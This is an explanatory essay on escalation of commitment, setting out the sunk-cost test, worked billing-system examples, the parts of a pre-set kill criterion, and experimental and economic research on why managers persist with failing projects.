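# Escalation of Commitment and Pre-Set Kill Criteria, in Organizations and at AI Companies

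## What escalation of commitment is and what a kill criterion contains

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. The investment may be money, time or effort, and the investor may be a person, a company or a government. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied the pattern since the 1970s to explain it and find remedies. One remedy is the kill criterion, a condition under which an organization will stop a project or withdraw a system, written before anyone knows the results. Companies that have spent heavily on building or using AI systems may one day have to act on such a condition, and whether they would do so depends partly on what it contains.

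In 1992 California's Department of Social Services began work on a statewide child-support software system, with a three-year schedule and a $75.5 million contract for Lockheed Martin. By 1995, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*, the system was still unfinished and its estimated cost had grown to $260 million. The overrun may be a sign of escalation but doesn't prove it, because a project can cost three times its budget and still be worth finishing. Whether this one was worth finishing depended on how much more money it needed in 1995 and how much a working system would have been worth to the state.

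Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, quote a definition by the management scholars Barry Staw and Jerry Ross. In an escalation situation, a course of action has brought costs, there is an opportunity to withdraw or persist, and the consequences of both are uncertain. The first condition excludes a team that spends its approved budget on schedule with no bad news, because it is just carrying out a plan. The second excludes a builder who is obliged by contract to finish. The third excludes a project whose outcome everyone knows, because it would then be clear whether to continue.

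Uncertainty also makes escalation hard to tell from reasonable persistence while a project is still running. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, built a simulation of repeated funding decisions in which spending ran past the point where benefits equal costs, even though the model contained no decision error. Overspending therefore does not prove bad judgment. It is fairer to ask whether continuing made sense at each point, given what the decision maker could have known then.

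Some researchers write of sunk cost effects, others of entrapment or escalation. In *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the field, Rice (2010) found several competing definitions of each term, and found that authors had not adequately defined even basic words such as "success" and "failure". Two studies of "escalation" may well have measured different things. De-escalation means reducing or ending commitment to a failing course of action. The definition in MIT Sloan Management Review includes significantly redirecting a project as well as abandoning it outright. That breadth is sensible, but it lets a manager announce a "redirection" and go on spending much as before.

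### The rational test

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that nobody can recover. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, requires officials to leave sunk costs out of an appraisal. They must still consider whether the things the money bought could be sold or put to another use. What an organization can recover by stopping now is the project's salvage value, which should be part of the decision.

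High Speed 2, a British railway project, shows why sunk costs need to be separated from recoverable ones. The government had spent £7.5 billion (in 2015 prices) on it by the end of 2019. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*, the government said it had not treated the whole sum as sunk because it could recover land and property costs if the railway did not go ahead.

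Finance scholars turned this reasoning into a rule in the 1960s. The version by Robichek and Van Horne, which *A Note on Abandonment Value and Capital Budgeting* (1970) quotes, is to abandon a project at the point when its abandonment value exceeds the present value of the cash flows that the firm still expects from it. Written as a test for continuing, with B for the expected value still to come, C for the cost still to come and S for the salvage value:

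continue only if B − C > S

Suppose a company has spent $80 million replacing its billing system and needs another $30 million to finish. The engineers estimate a one-in-five chance that the new system will work and save $100 million. Otherwise it will save nothing, so the average saving is $20 million. Finishing would therefore lose $10 million on average, while stopping today would bring in $5 million from selling the equipment. The company should stop, which leaves it $15 million better off on average than finishing.

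The 80 million already spent doesn't affect this comparison, and including it gives the same result. If the company finishes, it will have spent 110 million and received 20 million, a loss of 90 million. If it stops, it will have spent 80 million and recovered 5 million, a loss of 75 million. Stopping is still better by 15 million. The difference would be the same if the company had already spent 8 million or 800 million, because that money is gone whether it finishes or stops. Past spending nevertheless influences people's decisions, for psychological reasons that researchers have debated for decades.

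The test sometimes favors continuing. If finishing cost only 10 million, it would be worth a net 10 million, against 5 million for stopping, so the company should continue even though it would lose 70 million on the project overall. Persisting with a project that nobody should have started can be reasonable. In this example, finishing is the better choice if the remaining cost is below 15 million.

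Money that arrives later is also worth less. If the 20 million came five years from now, HM Treasury's 3.5% discount rate for most public projects would reduce it to about 16.8 million, and finishing would be worth roughly minus 13 million. The rule has also changed since the 1960s. *On Optimal Asset Abandonment and Replacement* credits Dyl and Long with a modification of it, and *Project Termination Announcements and the Market Value of the Firm* (Statman and Sepe, 1989) compares stopping today with continuing for at least one more period. A short continuation can be worth paying for if the company will learn something from it, a benefit economists call option value.

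Statman and Sepe also looked at share prices for evidence that managers break the rule. If managers stop projects as soon as stopping is worth more than continuing, the announcement of a termination should be bad news or no news to shareholders. If managers habitually hold on too long and shareholders know it, the announcement is good news, because the firm will waste less than shareholders had feared. Texas Instruments is their opening case. Its shares fell 25% in one day in June 1983 after it forecast a large loss, caused mainly by its home computers. In October it announced more losses and its exit from home computers, and its shares rose 22%.

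For the main test they left out cases like this one, where earnings news made the effect of the termination hard to isolate, and kept 70 terminations of loss-making operations. Over the two days around the announcement, the shares beat the market by 1.24% on average, more than in any two-day period in the months before. This fits the idea that managers delay terminations, but it is not strong evidence. Only 40 of the 70 shares beat the market, and their table shows a larger average gain, 1.43%, some ten weeks after the announcements.

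### The five parts of a kill criterion

A kill criterion turns the rational test into an instruction that people can carry out on a particular day. Wharton Global Youth Program's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives a formula for individuals from Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who now advises companies. The person chooses a state and a date, and quits if they have, or have not, reached that state by that date. Duke's example from poker is leaving the table after losing $2,000. A tool sheet from Wharton Executive Education (2023), based on her book *Quit*, separates kill criteria, which cover problems too big to overcome, from plans for obstacles a team can get past.

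An organization needs more than a state and a date, since the person who writes the rule, the person who takes the measurement and the person who can stop the money are often three different people. A complete criterion for an organization has five parts:

- what someone will measure
- the threshold
- the date of the check
- the action that follows
- who decides, and who may change the rule

Much of the practical experience with such rules comes from public land and wildlife management. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, studied six cases in which American agencies had committed themselves to "triggers", actions they would take if monitoring showed a particular result. The disputes they found were about the same parts of the rules: who does the monitoring and assures its quality, where the trigger point is and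 who sets it, what exactly follows, and how anyone can enforce it.

They judged setting the threshold to be the most difficult question. The rational test puts it at the result where finishing and stopping are worth the same, but somebody has to guess how an early measurement relates to the project's final value, and people with different interests guess differently. In their scheme, a yellow-light trigger calls for a slower pace or a change of approach, while a red-light trigger marks a legal standard that the agency may not cross. A kill criterion corresponds to a red-light trigger, though an organization can sensibly put a yellow one before it.

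A dominant theme in Schultz and Nie's cases was the difficulty of enforcing monitoring commitments and the actions that triggers call for. As background, they describe how agencies seek discretion and how the language of flexible management can enlarge it. In its planning rules of 2005 and 2008, the United States Forest Service presented its forest plans as "strategic and aspirational" and dropped some of the clearest standards that outsiders could hold it to, including one on the viability of wildlife populations. A kill criterion is similarly hard to enforce if the project's own managers may reinterpret it on the day of the check.

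For the billing system, the company could have written this on the day it approved the project:

> On June 30 of the third year, the internal audit department will run the new system on 10,000 customer accounts drawn at random. If the system bills fewer than 9,500 of them correctly, or if the test does not take place that day, the company will stop the project, sign no further contracts and sell the equipment. The finance director will give the order. Only the board may change the number or the date, by a written vote before the test begins.

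The number 9,500 rests on a judgment by the engineers that a system still below that mark so late has about one chance in five of ever working. This is the judgment that produced the average yield of 20 million. The clause about a missed test is there because delay is the easiest way around a deadline. Many companies would write something closer to this:

> If progress proves seriously disappointing, management will reassess the project and take appropriate steps.

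Suppose that on June 30 the system bills 8,700 accounts correctly. Under the complete criterion, the finance director stops the project, and the company recovers 5 million and keeps the 30 million it would have spent. Under the vague one, the project manager can argue that the project is making progress, since the figure was 8,000 in the spring, and that a gain of 700 is hardly a serious disappointment. Because nobody has fixed a date, the manager can also argue that the fair time to judge is after the next release. If a director insists, management can comply with the criterion by holding a meeting, which counts as reassessing, and approving a new schedule and the 30 million, which counts as an appropriate step.

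Laboratory work gives some support to the distinction. *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment* reports an experiment in which subjects repeatedly allocated money to marketing a software product. Subjects who had received ambiguous feedback in the early rounds spent more when the results turned bad, while those who had received clear feedback did not. Having a standard for judging the feedback reduced the escalation. Henderson and colleagues report a pilot study in which people chose a strategy for a quiz and then heard that they were doing badly. People who had resolved only to always pursue the best strategy were no more likely to switch than people who had made no resolution. Those who had also made a specific plan to switch if the feedback was disappointing were more likely to do so, although they were no more dissatisfied with their first strategy than the others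 were. Both experiments used small stakes, and neither put anyone's career at risk.

Writing the rule early might help because its author does not yet have a failure to defend. On the day of approval, none of the 80 million has been spent, and the sponsor loses nothing by setting the passing mark at 9,500 and may even look prudent. Three years later, the same sponsor would know that the system scores 8,700 and would be tempted to set the mark at 8,500. Duke advises setting the criteria in advance, when emotions have less hold, according to a summary by the podcast Coaching for Leaders. But people know least about a project before it starts, so even an honestly chosen threshold may turn out to be wrong. The criterion therefore has to allow for amendment, but only someone other than the sponsor should be able to amend it, and only before the result comes in.

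## Why people put more into a course that is failing

The case for writing a kill criterion early assumes that people judge a project differently once they have a failure to defend. Psychologists have tested that assumption, and several rival explanations of why people persist, since the 1970s. Which explanation is right affects who should review a failing project. If people escalate to protect their belief in their own good judgment, someone who had no part in the original decision should judge better. If they escalate because money has already been spent, or because the project is nearly finished, that person may be just as likely to carry on.

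### Justifying an earlier decision

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Barry Staw, 1976) reported the experiment that started the field. Its 240 business students each played a financial executive at a large company whose earnings were falling. The directors had decided to put an extra $10 million into developing either Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students made the choice themselves and wrote a short justification, while others read that somebody else had already made it.

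The story then jumped forward five years. Some students learned that the chosen division had begun to make a profit while the other went on losing money, and the rest learned the opposite. Each student then divided $20 million between the two divisions. Staw had four groups, based on who had made the first choice and how it had turned out, and he compared how much of the new money each group gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

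Students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it far more money than students who had inherited the same failing choice. They also gave it more than students gave to a successful division they had picked. There was no single correct way to split the $20 million, since a reasonable person could think the weaker division needed the money more, so the evidence of bias is the difference between the groups. Who made the earlier decision doesn't affect what either division will earn. Sunk cost can't explain the difference either, because the first $10 million had already been spent in every group.

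Staw's explanation was self-justification. Withdrawing the money would mean admitting a mistake, while a recovery paid for with new money would prove the first decision right. In *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) looked for the feeling behind this by having 183 people play a similar role and measuring their cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with how they see themselves. Dissonance varied with responsibility and helped explain how much people invested.

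Later attempts to reproduce Staw's result have been less successful. Singer and Singer (1986) used only his most important condition, in which people are responsible for a choice that has failed, and found no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's share, and others divided the money about equally. But the study had no group that had inherited the decision, so it could not test the difference on which Staw's argument rests. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) tested decisions about advertising and product design, and found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons with 365 subjects.

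The most direct failure to replicate Staw's result came from Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021). They translated his scenario into Polish and recruited 425 people, partly by word of mouth and social media and partly from a paid online panel. After dropping those who had answered implausibly fast or slowly, they had 365, about one and a half times Staw's sample. They found no detectable effect on the allocations from responsibility (F = 0.05, p = 0.83) or from the combination of responsibility and bad results, which was Staw's main finding (F = 0.15, p = 0.70). People gave more to whichever division was doing better, but this difference explained only about 1.6% of the variation in what they gave.

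In the same study, being good with numbers made no difference to how much people escalated, and neither did a tendency to question their first intuition. Only 40 of the unpaid participants took the easy option of splitting the money evenly, and excluding them changed almost nothing, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results.

Still, the replication was not exact. Staw's students had to justify their first choice in writing. The Polish team dropped that step because Staw's hypothesis does not mention it and because writing might help people remember the facts. But if self-justification is the cause, writing the defense may have made the students feel responsible. The team also did not test whether participants had understood the scenario. Finally, Staw's effect was concentrated in one group out of four, which makes it harder to detect than a difference between two halves of the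 sample.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2025) found partial support for Staw. The study was preregistered, meaning that its hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one mixed result and one failed replication, the Polish one. These results suggest that responsibility for a decision sometimes makes people escalate, but that the effect is weaker or more dependent on circumstances than textbooks have implied. A company whose only safeguard was replacing the person in charge would therefore be relying on a doubtful finding.

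### Money already spent

Sunk cost could lead people to persist even when they have nothing to justify. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, ran the experiments that most later work cites. They begin with a 1981 United States Senate debate over the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, in which one senator argued that stopping after $1.1 billion of spending would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer allow that the senators may have had other motives, but note that the senators evidently expected the argument to persuade.

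In one of the experiments, the first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket at a university theater were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. Everyone held the same booklet of tickets by then, so the price they had paid should not have affected their attendance.

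This is a rare sunk-cost experiment with real money and real behavior, but it is weaker evidence than people often suggest when they cite it as proof. The difference in attendance faded over the last five plays (2.28, 1.84 and 2.18 tickets). The first-half differences are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient, and the discount had no significant effect over the whole season. A $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did.

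Arkes and Blumer also asked students about two ski trips. You have paid $100 for a weekend in Michigan and $50 for one in Wisconsin, which you expect to enjoy more. You then notice that both are on the same weekend, and you can't return or sell either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose the more expensive trip, though they expected to enjoy it less. When Arkes and Blumer asked another 181 students the same question, only about a third chose that trip, and those taking an economics course were no less likely to choose it than the others.

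A bigger doubt comes from a variant of the question in which the student has won a free trip on the radio and learns from a travel agent that the Michigan trip is worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. Nobody has spent anything, yet 44 of 86 students chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer treated this as a test of whether it matters that the money is one's own. The result also suggests that some students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what the question said about enjoyment. If so, the original question overstates the pull of sunk cost.

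In the best-known scenario, which is closer to business, the student imagines being president of an airline company that has nearly finished developing a plane that radar can't detect. A rival then starts selling one that is faster and cheaper to run, and the student must decide whether to spend the last of the company's research money on finishing the plane. Arkes and Blumer varied the amounts and whose problem it was.

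| What the student read | Already spent | Still to spend | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are president, the plane is 90% finished | $9 million | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Another company, the plane is 90% finished | $9 million | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| You are president, an employee proposes the plane | nothing | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| You are president, an employee proposes the plane | nothing | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
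| Another company, an employee proposes the plane | nothing | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Being president raised the figure from 64% to 85%, which fits self-justification. But most students also advised a company they had no connection with to continue, so the wish to defend one's own decision can be only part of the cause. Olivola (2018) studied this interpersonal sunk-cost effect in eight experiments with 6,076 paid participants, using samples several times larger than Arkes and Blumer's. In one scenario, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake when somebody else had put time, effort and money into it.

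Arkes and Blumer think the motive is a wish not to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine having two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, as economists would expect, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. In another scenario, a printing firm can buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. Of the students who read that the firm had just bought new delivery trucks, 77% said it should buy the press. Only 53% agreed when the firm had just bought a new press of its own, although the competitor's press would have improved its printing by the same proportion. In that case the wish to avoid waste led people to spend too little.

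*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) tests real choices with real consequences more cleanly than the theater study. Subjects worked at a task to earn a lottery, then could exchange it for one that was better by any standard. Even so, 23% mistakenly kept the original. About a third of the effect came from the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they already own, so roughly 15% of subjects may have kept their lottery because of the work they had put in. Unlike the Polish team, Ronayne and colleagues found that a habit of questioning first intuitions did matter.

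Jijie Wang and Mark Keil of Georgia State University tried to measure the size of the sunk cost effect across laboratory experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005) was an early version. Wang's later paper, *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, covers 20 experiments. The average effect was large, and it was larger when the scenario involved an information technology project. Such averages tend to be too high because journals have been more likely to publish experiments that found an effect. Most of the 20 experiments probably also shared the weaknesses of the plane scenario.

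### Choosing between losses

Sunk costs may also change how people judge further losses. Arkes and Blumer draw on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. In this account, people measure an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. To someone already far behind, losing more therefore matters little compared with the chance of getting back to the start. Arkes and Blumer cite a study of racetrack betting that fits this account, in which long shots were most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors had lost money.

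The economist Richard Thaler used the idea to explain why someone who has paid for a football ticket will sit through a blizzard that would keep the holder of a free ticket at home. Suppose, for illustration, that the pain of losing some amount equals its square root. The blizzard is as bad as losing $16, which is 4 units of pain, and the game is worth 4 units of pleasure. Someone with a free ticket ends up at zero whether he goes or stays home, so he is indifferent. A friend who paid $9 for his ticket is at minus 3 if he stays home. If he goes, he combines the ticket and the storm into a single loss of $25, which is 5 units of pain, and the pleasure of the game brings him to minus 1. He therefore prefers to go. If he counted the storm separately from the ticket, he would be at minus 3 either way and would also be indifferent.

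The same curve changes the decision about the billing system. By the rational test, spending another $30 million for a possible $100 million is better than stopping and recovering $5 million only if the chance of success is above 35%. But a manager who counts from the day the company approved the project includes the $80 million already spent. For this manager, stopping means a certain loss of $75 million, while finishing means a loss of $10 million if the project succeeds or $110 million if it fails. On the square-root curve, finishing looks better to this manager once the chance of success is above about 25%.

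A manager who arrived this morning and measures gains and losses from today sees a choice between a certain gain of $5 million and a gamble that would either gain $70 million or lose $30 million. On the same curve, this manager would want about a 56% chance of success before taking the gamble. The project and the attitude to risk are the same, and only the starting point differs. A curve with a gentler bend would bring both figures nearer to 35%, so the exact numbers mean little, but the new manager would still want the higher chance.

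According to prospect theory, people also dislike a certain loss out of proportion to its size. Stopping a failing project usually makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance, however small, of avoiding it.

Loss framing explains why the students in the plane scenario would advise another company to continue, which self-justification does not. It explains the Polish replication less well, because people who read about a failing division there gave it less money, whether they or someone else had chosen it. Perhaps they didn't feel they were behind, since the scenario gave them $20 million of new money to spend. Writing a kill criterion early also helps against loss framing, because there is not yet a loss to recover.

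### Nearness to the end

The plane scenario doesn't separate the effect of past spending from the effect of being offered a good deal. In every version where the company had already spent money, the plane was also 90% finished, so $1 million would complete a $10 million plane. When the company had spent nothing, students were offered either a $1 million plane for $1 million or a $10 million plane for $10 million. Arkes and Blumer added the $10 million version to rule out the possibility that students had rejected the cheaper plane because it seemed inferior. They did not include a version where a company that had spent nothing could finish someone else's $10 million plane for $1 million.

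That missing case matters because finishing may have been sensible. Suppose the finished plane would bring in $3 million, even with a better rival on the market. Spending the last $1 million is then a good decision and spending $10 million from scratch is a bad one, so a rational student would approve the first and reject the second. Sunk costs and small remaining costs usually go together, since spending money on a project tends to reduce the cost of finishing it. Experimenters who later varied the two separately concluded that nearness to completion had caused much of the effect earlier researchers had attributed to sunk cost.

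Someone who has finished 90% of a project may also want to complete it for the sake of finishing, even when the benefit doesn't justify the remaining work. Researchers find this hard to distinguish from a sensible decision to continue, as Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf pointed out in a 1984 paper that Arkes and Blumer discuss. A person who has waited a long time for a bus may have good reason not to call a taxi, even if they seem to be waiting only because of the time already spent. If the bus is coming, each minute brings it closer. Waiting becomes unreasonable only if the wait so far is evidence that the bus isn't running.

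Managers of software projects find it hard to know how much work remains, which Wang gives as a reason for the larger effects in IT scenarios. Software is intangible, so nobody can see how much is missing, and teams tend to report that a system is 90% complete for a very long time. A manager who believes that figure will think a little more money will buy the whole benefit. The billing system was worth finishing for another $10 million but not for $30 million, so if the estimate is always "nearly done", continuing can look rational every year. A kill criterion should therefore measure what the system can do instead of what share of the work the team thinks it has done.

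### Hope

Commitment may also change the estimates people base their decisions on. In a follow-up to the plane scenario, Arkes and Blumer asked students for the chance, from 0 to 100, that the finished plane would be a financial success. The 76 students whose company had already spent the money gave an average of 41, and the 82 whose company had spent nothing gave an average of 34. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or deciding to continue made them optimistic. The first group may also have been more optimistic because their plane was nearly finished.

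A seven-point gap would often be enough to change the decision. The billing system is worth finishing if its chance of success is above 35%, so a manager whose unbiased estimate would have been 30%, but who now believes 37%, will do the calculation correctly and continue. Teaching managers to ignore sunk costs would not help in such a case, because the sunk cost has affected only the estimate and is not itself part of the calculation.

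*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research that compares the proposed causes of escalation and the theories behind them. Dustin Sleesman, its first author, later worked on a review of studies set outside the laboratory. The studies covered entrepreneurs with failing ventures, government agencies that kept funding weak programs, climbers in bad weather on Mount Everest, and a hospital in England that kept up unsafe practices and inefficient policies for more than a decade. He says positivity was the factor that appeared consistently in all of these settings. Case studies like these can't show how much optimism mattered compared with other causes, and researchers who pick failures to study will find many people who were too optimistic. But the cases do suggest that optimism is a bigger part of the problem outside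 the laboratory than Staw's design could show.

### Students and managers

Most of this evidence comes from students who read a page of text and made one choice. In Staw's experiment, being responsible for a decision meant having picked a division a few minutes earlier and defended the choice in a paragraph, whereas a manager may have spent three years recruiting the team. The students' money was imaginary, nobody would review their decision, and they could not ask for more information or try a smaller step first.

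Imaginary choices probably exaggerate at least some of the effects. The Polish paper in Economics and Business Review cites an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), who gave the same participants both the usual hypothetical scenarios and a task in which their choices had consequences. People showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the scenarios but the reverse in the task, where they invested less after having spent more. Their answers about what an imaginary president should do may therefore not predict even their own behavior.

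But the effect sometimes persists when the stakes are real. Nearly a quarter of the subjects in the lottery experiment kept a prize that was plainly worse than the one on offer. In penny auctions, where every bidder pays their last bid but only the highest bidder gets the product, economists have found bidders acting as though the money they had already spent were a reason to keep bidding.

Experienced managers also put more into failing projects, though fewer experiments have tested them. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester studied how an earlier mistake affects the next decision about a new product. The effect depended on whether the managers had persisted with a failing project or given up too soon on a promising one. A one-shot experiment with students can't detect this, because the students have no earlier mistakes in the scenario. Managers learn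 from their history, but they may learn the wrong lesson, for instance by becoming reluctant to cancel anything after one cancellation they regret.

The evidence closest to ordinary business comes from banks. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined actual commercial lending decisions and found escalation among professional lenders, even though their employers had taken steps to prevent it. Some bankers resisted lowering a borrower's rating when doing so would have brought closer supervision, and they increased their commitment to those same borrowers. Self-justification or hope that the borrower would recover could explain this. But downgrading a loan also brings scrutiny of the banker's own work, so even a banker who judges the loan accurately has a reason to delay.

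## When persisting serves the manager or the firm

A banker who puts off downgrading a loan may know that the borrower is in trouble. Economists have explained much escalation as the choice of people like this, who see the project's prospects clearly. Continuing may benefit the organization, because it provides information or because past spending has changed what the organization can do next, or it may benefit only the manager who decides. Teaching people to ignore sunk costs would help in neither case, and a rule that stopped every doubtful project would harm organizations that had good reason to continue.

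### Paying to learn more

Finishing the billing system would lose $10 million on average, and stopping would bring in $5 million. Suppose the company can spend an extra $4 million to try the half-built system on one region's accounts before committing the remaining $30 million. The engineers see a 25% chance that the trial will go well, in which case the finished system would be worth $70 million on average. If the trial goes badly, that figure drops to about $3.3 million. Weighted by their probabilities, the two forecasts still average $20 million, because the company can't expect a trial to raise its forecast on average.

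After a good trial, the company would spend $30 million to get $70 million, a gain of 40. After a bad one, it would sell the equipment for 5. In millions, the trial is therefore worth:

0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 5 − 4 = 9.75

This is nearly twice what the company would get by stopping at once. The difference is the option value of continuing for a while to learn more. The company could pay up to $8.75 million for the trial and still do no worse than by stopping. Yet its accounts would show only that it had put more money into a project that was already failing.

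Two checks help show when a manager is using option value as an excuse. First, the trial's result must be able to change the decision. If even a good trial raised the forecast only to $32 million, finishing would gain $2 million and stopping would gain $5 million, so the company would stop regardless of the result and waste the $4 million spent on the trial. Second, the equipment must keep its salvage value during the delay. If the buyer went elsewhere during the trial, the plan would be worth $6 million instead of $9.75 million, hardly better than the $5 million from stopping today.

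The case for a second trial is much weaker, because after a bad result the system has about one chance in thirty of working. Even a test that showed for certain whether the system works would then be worth only about $2.2 million, so another $4 million trial would be a waste. A manager who responds to each disappointing trial by asking for another is spending more than the information is worth.

Stopping can also be hard to reverse. If the company dismisses the team and later finds that the system would have worked, it must hire and train people again. The more this would cost, the more reason the company has to wait when the evidence is unclear. Rebuilding often costs about as much as the company has already spent, so a manager who correctly weighs the cost of rebuilding may appear to be honoring sunk costs.

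### Past spending that still matters

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to take sunk costs into account, because they carry information or affect reputation, or because money and time are limited.

Like a long wait for a bus, past spending on a project can be a sign that the project is nearly finished or that it may never be finished, depending on what people knew about it beforehand.

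A limited budget can make finishing a project the firm's best option. Suppose a company has spent $80 million on a billing system and has $30 million left, plus $5 million from selling the equipment if it stops. An outside supplier offers a reliable system for $50 million. The company could have bought that system at the start but no longer has enough money, so finishing its own may be the best choice it can afford. Reputation can also matter to the firm as well as to its managers, because suppliers may be reluctant to buy special machinery for a customer that often abandons its projects.

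All of this is consistent with the Treasury's instruction to leave sunk costs out of an appraisal. In each case, past spending matters because it has changed future costs, future benefits or the options still available, and the appraiser should count those changes directly.

Past spending may also be a clue to information a company has forgotten. *Mnemonomics* (2011), an article on the origin of sunk-cost biases, starts from the idea that memory is limited. A company would not have agreed to spend $80 million without a promising forecast, so a manager who has forgotten the forecast can reasonably treat the large sum as a sign that it was good. An experiment in the article gives the theory some support. A company can avoid the problem by recording the forecast and the reasons for it on the day it approves the project.

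People may also stick to a choice because they never had a clear preference. The business school IESE summarizes a paper in which Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue that it is then rational to keep to the first choice for consistency. This could explain some of the loyalty in Staw's experiment, where students had little reason to prefer Consumer Products to Industrial Products. But it can't explain why they gave more money to a division they had picked when it failed than when it succeeded.

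### What others learn when a manager stops

A manager who stops a project often admits that the original choice was wrong. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, showed that this alone can make an unbiased manager persist. In their model, a manager runs her own small firm for a time and then looks for a job with a larger one. She has to choose between two projects, and the better choice depends on a fact that she may not discover before choosing. A talented manager is one who is more likely to discover it in time, but nobody, including her, knows whether she is talented.

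If the manager discovers the fact in time, she picks the right project. If not, she guesses, and learns the truth when the project is partly built. She can still switch after a wrong guess, and the model assumes that switching earns more than it costs. But only she has seen the information. Future employers see which projects she pursued and whether the final income was high or low, and either project can produce high or low income.

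Employers who see a manager switch projects know that she learned the truth late. If she continues, she may have known it from the start, she may have guessed right, or she may be hiding a wrong guess. Continuing is therefore better for her reputation than switching, even if the project earns little, because a well-chosen project can also earn little.

An invented example shows how much a manager can gain by persisting. Suppose half of all managers are talented, and that talented managers learn early which choice is right 80% of the time and the others 40%. The rest learn only after guessing, and half of them guess wrong. If every manager who guesses wrong switches, 10% of the talented and 30% of the others will switch. Employers will then put the chance that a manager is talented at 25% if she switches and about 56% if she continues. Suppose also that pay rises in proportion to this estimate,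 and that a manager whom everyone believes to be talented earns $4 million more than one whom everyone believes to be untalented. Switching then costs a manager $1.25 million in future pay.

She will switch if the better project would bring her more than that. If it would bring less, she and other managers in her position have a reason to hide their mistakes. The more of them do so, the less employers can conclude from seeing a manager continue. If nobody switched, the estimate for those who continue would fall to 50%, and switching would cost her $1 million. In this example, which ignores what employers learn from the final income, managers always switch if the gain is above $1.25 million, never if it is below $1 million, and some of the time in between. Kanodia and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one family of strategies, though they don't claim to have found every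 possible outcome.

On this account, escalation should not occur when everyone sees what the manager sees, because employers learn nothing new from her decision. It should be more common where talent makes a big difference to pay, and rare among managers whose reputation is already settled. If employers were 99% sure that the manager in the example was talented, switching would cost her less than $0.1 million.

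Kanodia and colleagues also sketch a longer project, in which the manager may discover the truth at any stage. The later she discovers it, the worse it reflects on her and the more money she has already spent. She would therefore switch early in the project but not late. Such managers would persist more when they had spent more, as in the sunk cost experiments, even though they give no weight to the money itself.

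In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) model a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates her own information. Later she becomes too conservative and will not change her investments when new information arrives.

Her behavior makes sense because a bold first decision and small later revisions are signs of good judgment. Suppose two managers are deciding how far to depart from a company's usual budget, and the right budget typically differs from the usual one by $10 million. One manager's private estimates are typically off by $5 million and the other's by $10 million. If both use their estimates properly, the better forecaster's first decision will typically depart from the usual budget by about $8.9 million and the weaker one's by about $7.1 million, because the weaker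 one has less reason to trust the estimate. When each receives a second estimate as accurate as the first, the better forecaster will typically revise the decision by about $3.0 million and the weaker one by about $4.1 million. A manager who wants to seem able therefore has a reason to start too boldly and revise too little.

This result arises only because other people are judging the manager's competence, and it doesn't depend on a pay scheme that rewards or punishes risk. Prendergast and Stole relate it to cognitive dissonance. The resemblance makes the cause hard to identify, because a manager who sticks to a course to protect her reputation behaves much like one who can't admit the mistake to herself.

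Concern for reputation doesn't always lead to persistence. In a model by Camara and Dupuis, cited in *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026), an expert can avoid evaluation by recommending inaction. A manager might likewise stop a promising project early so that nobody finds out whether it would have worked. Theorists also disagree about whether people with strong reputations have more to fear from being wrong. In Kanodia and colleagues' model, an established reputation makes it easier to admit a mistake. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) describes conditions under which experts of high standing become more cautious about recommending risks because their failures are more visible. It also gives a counterexample in which the relationship can reverse.

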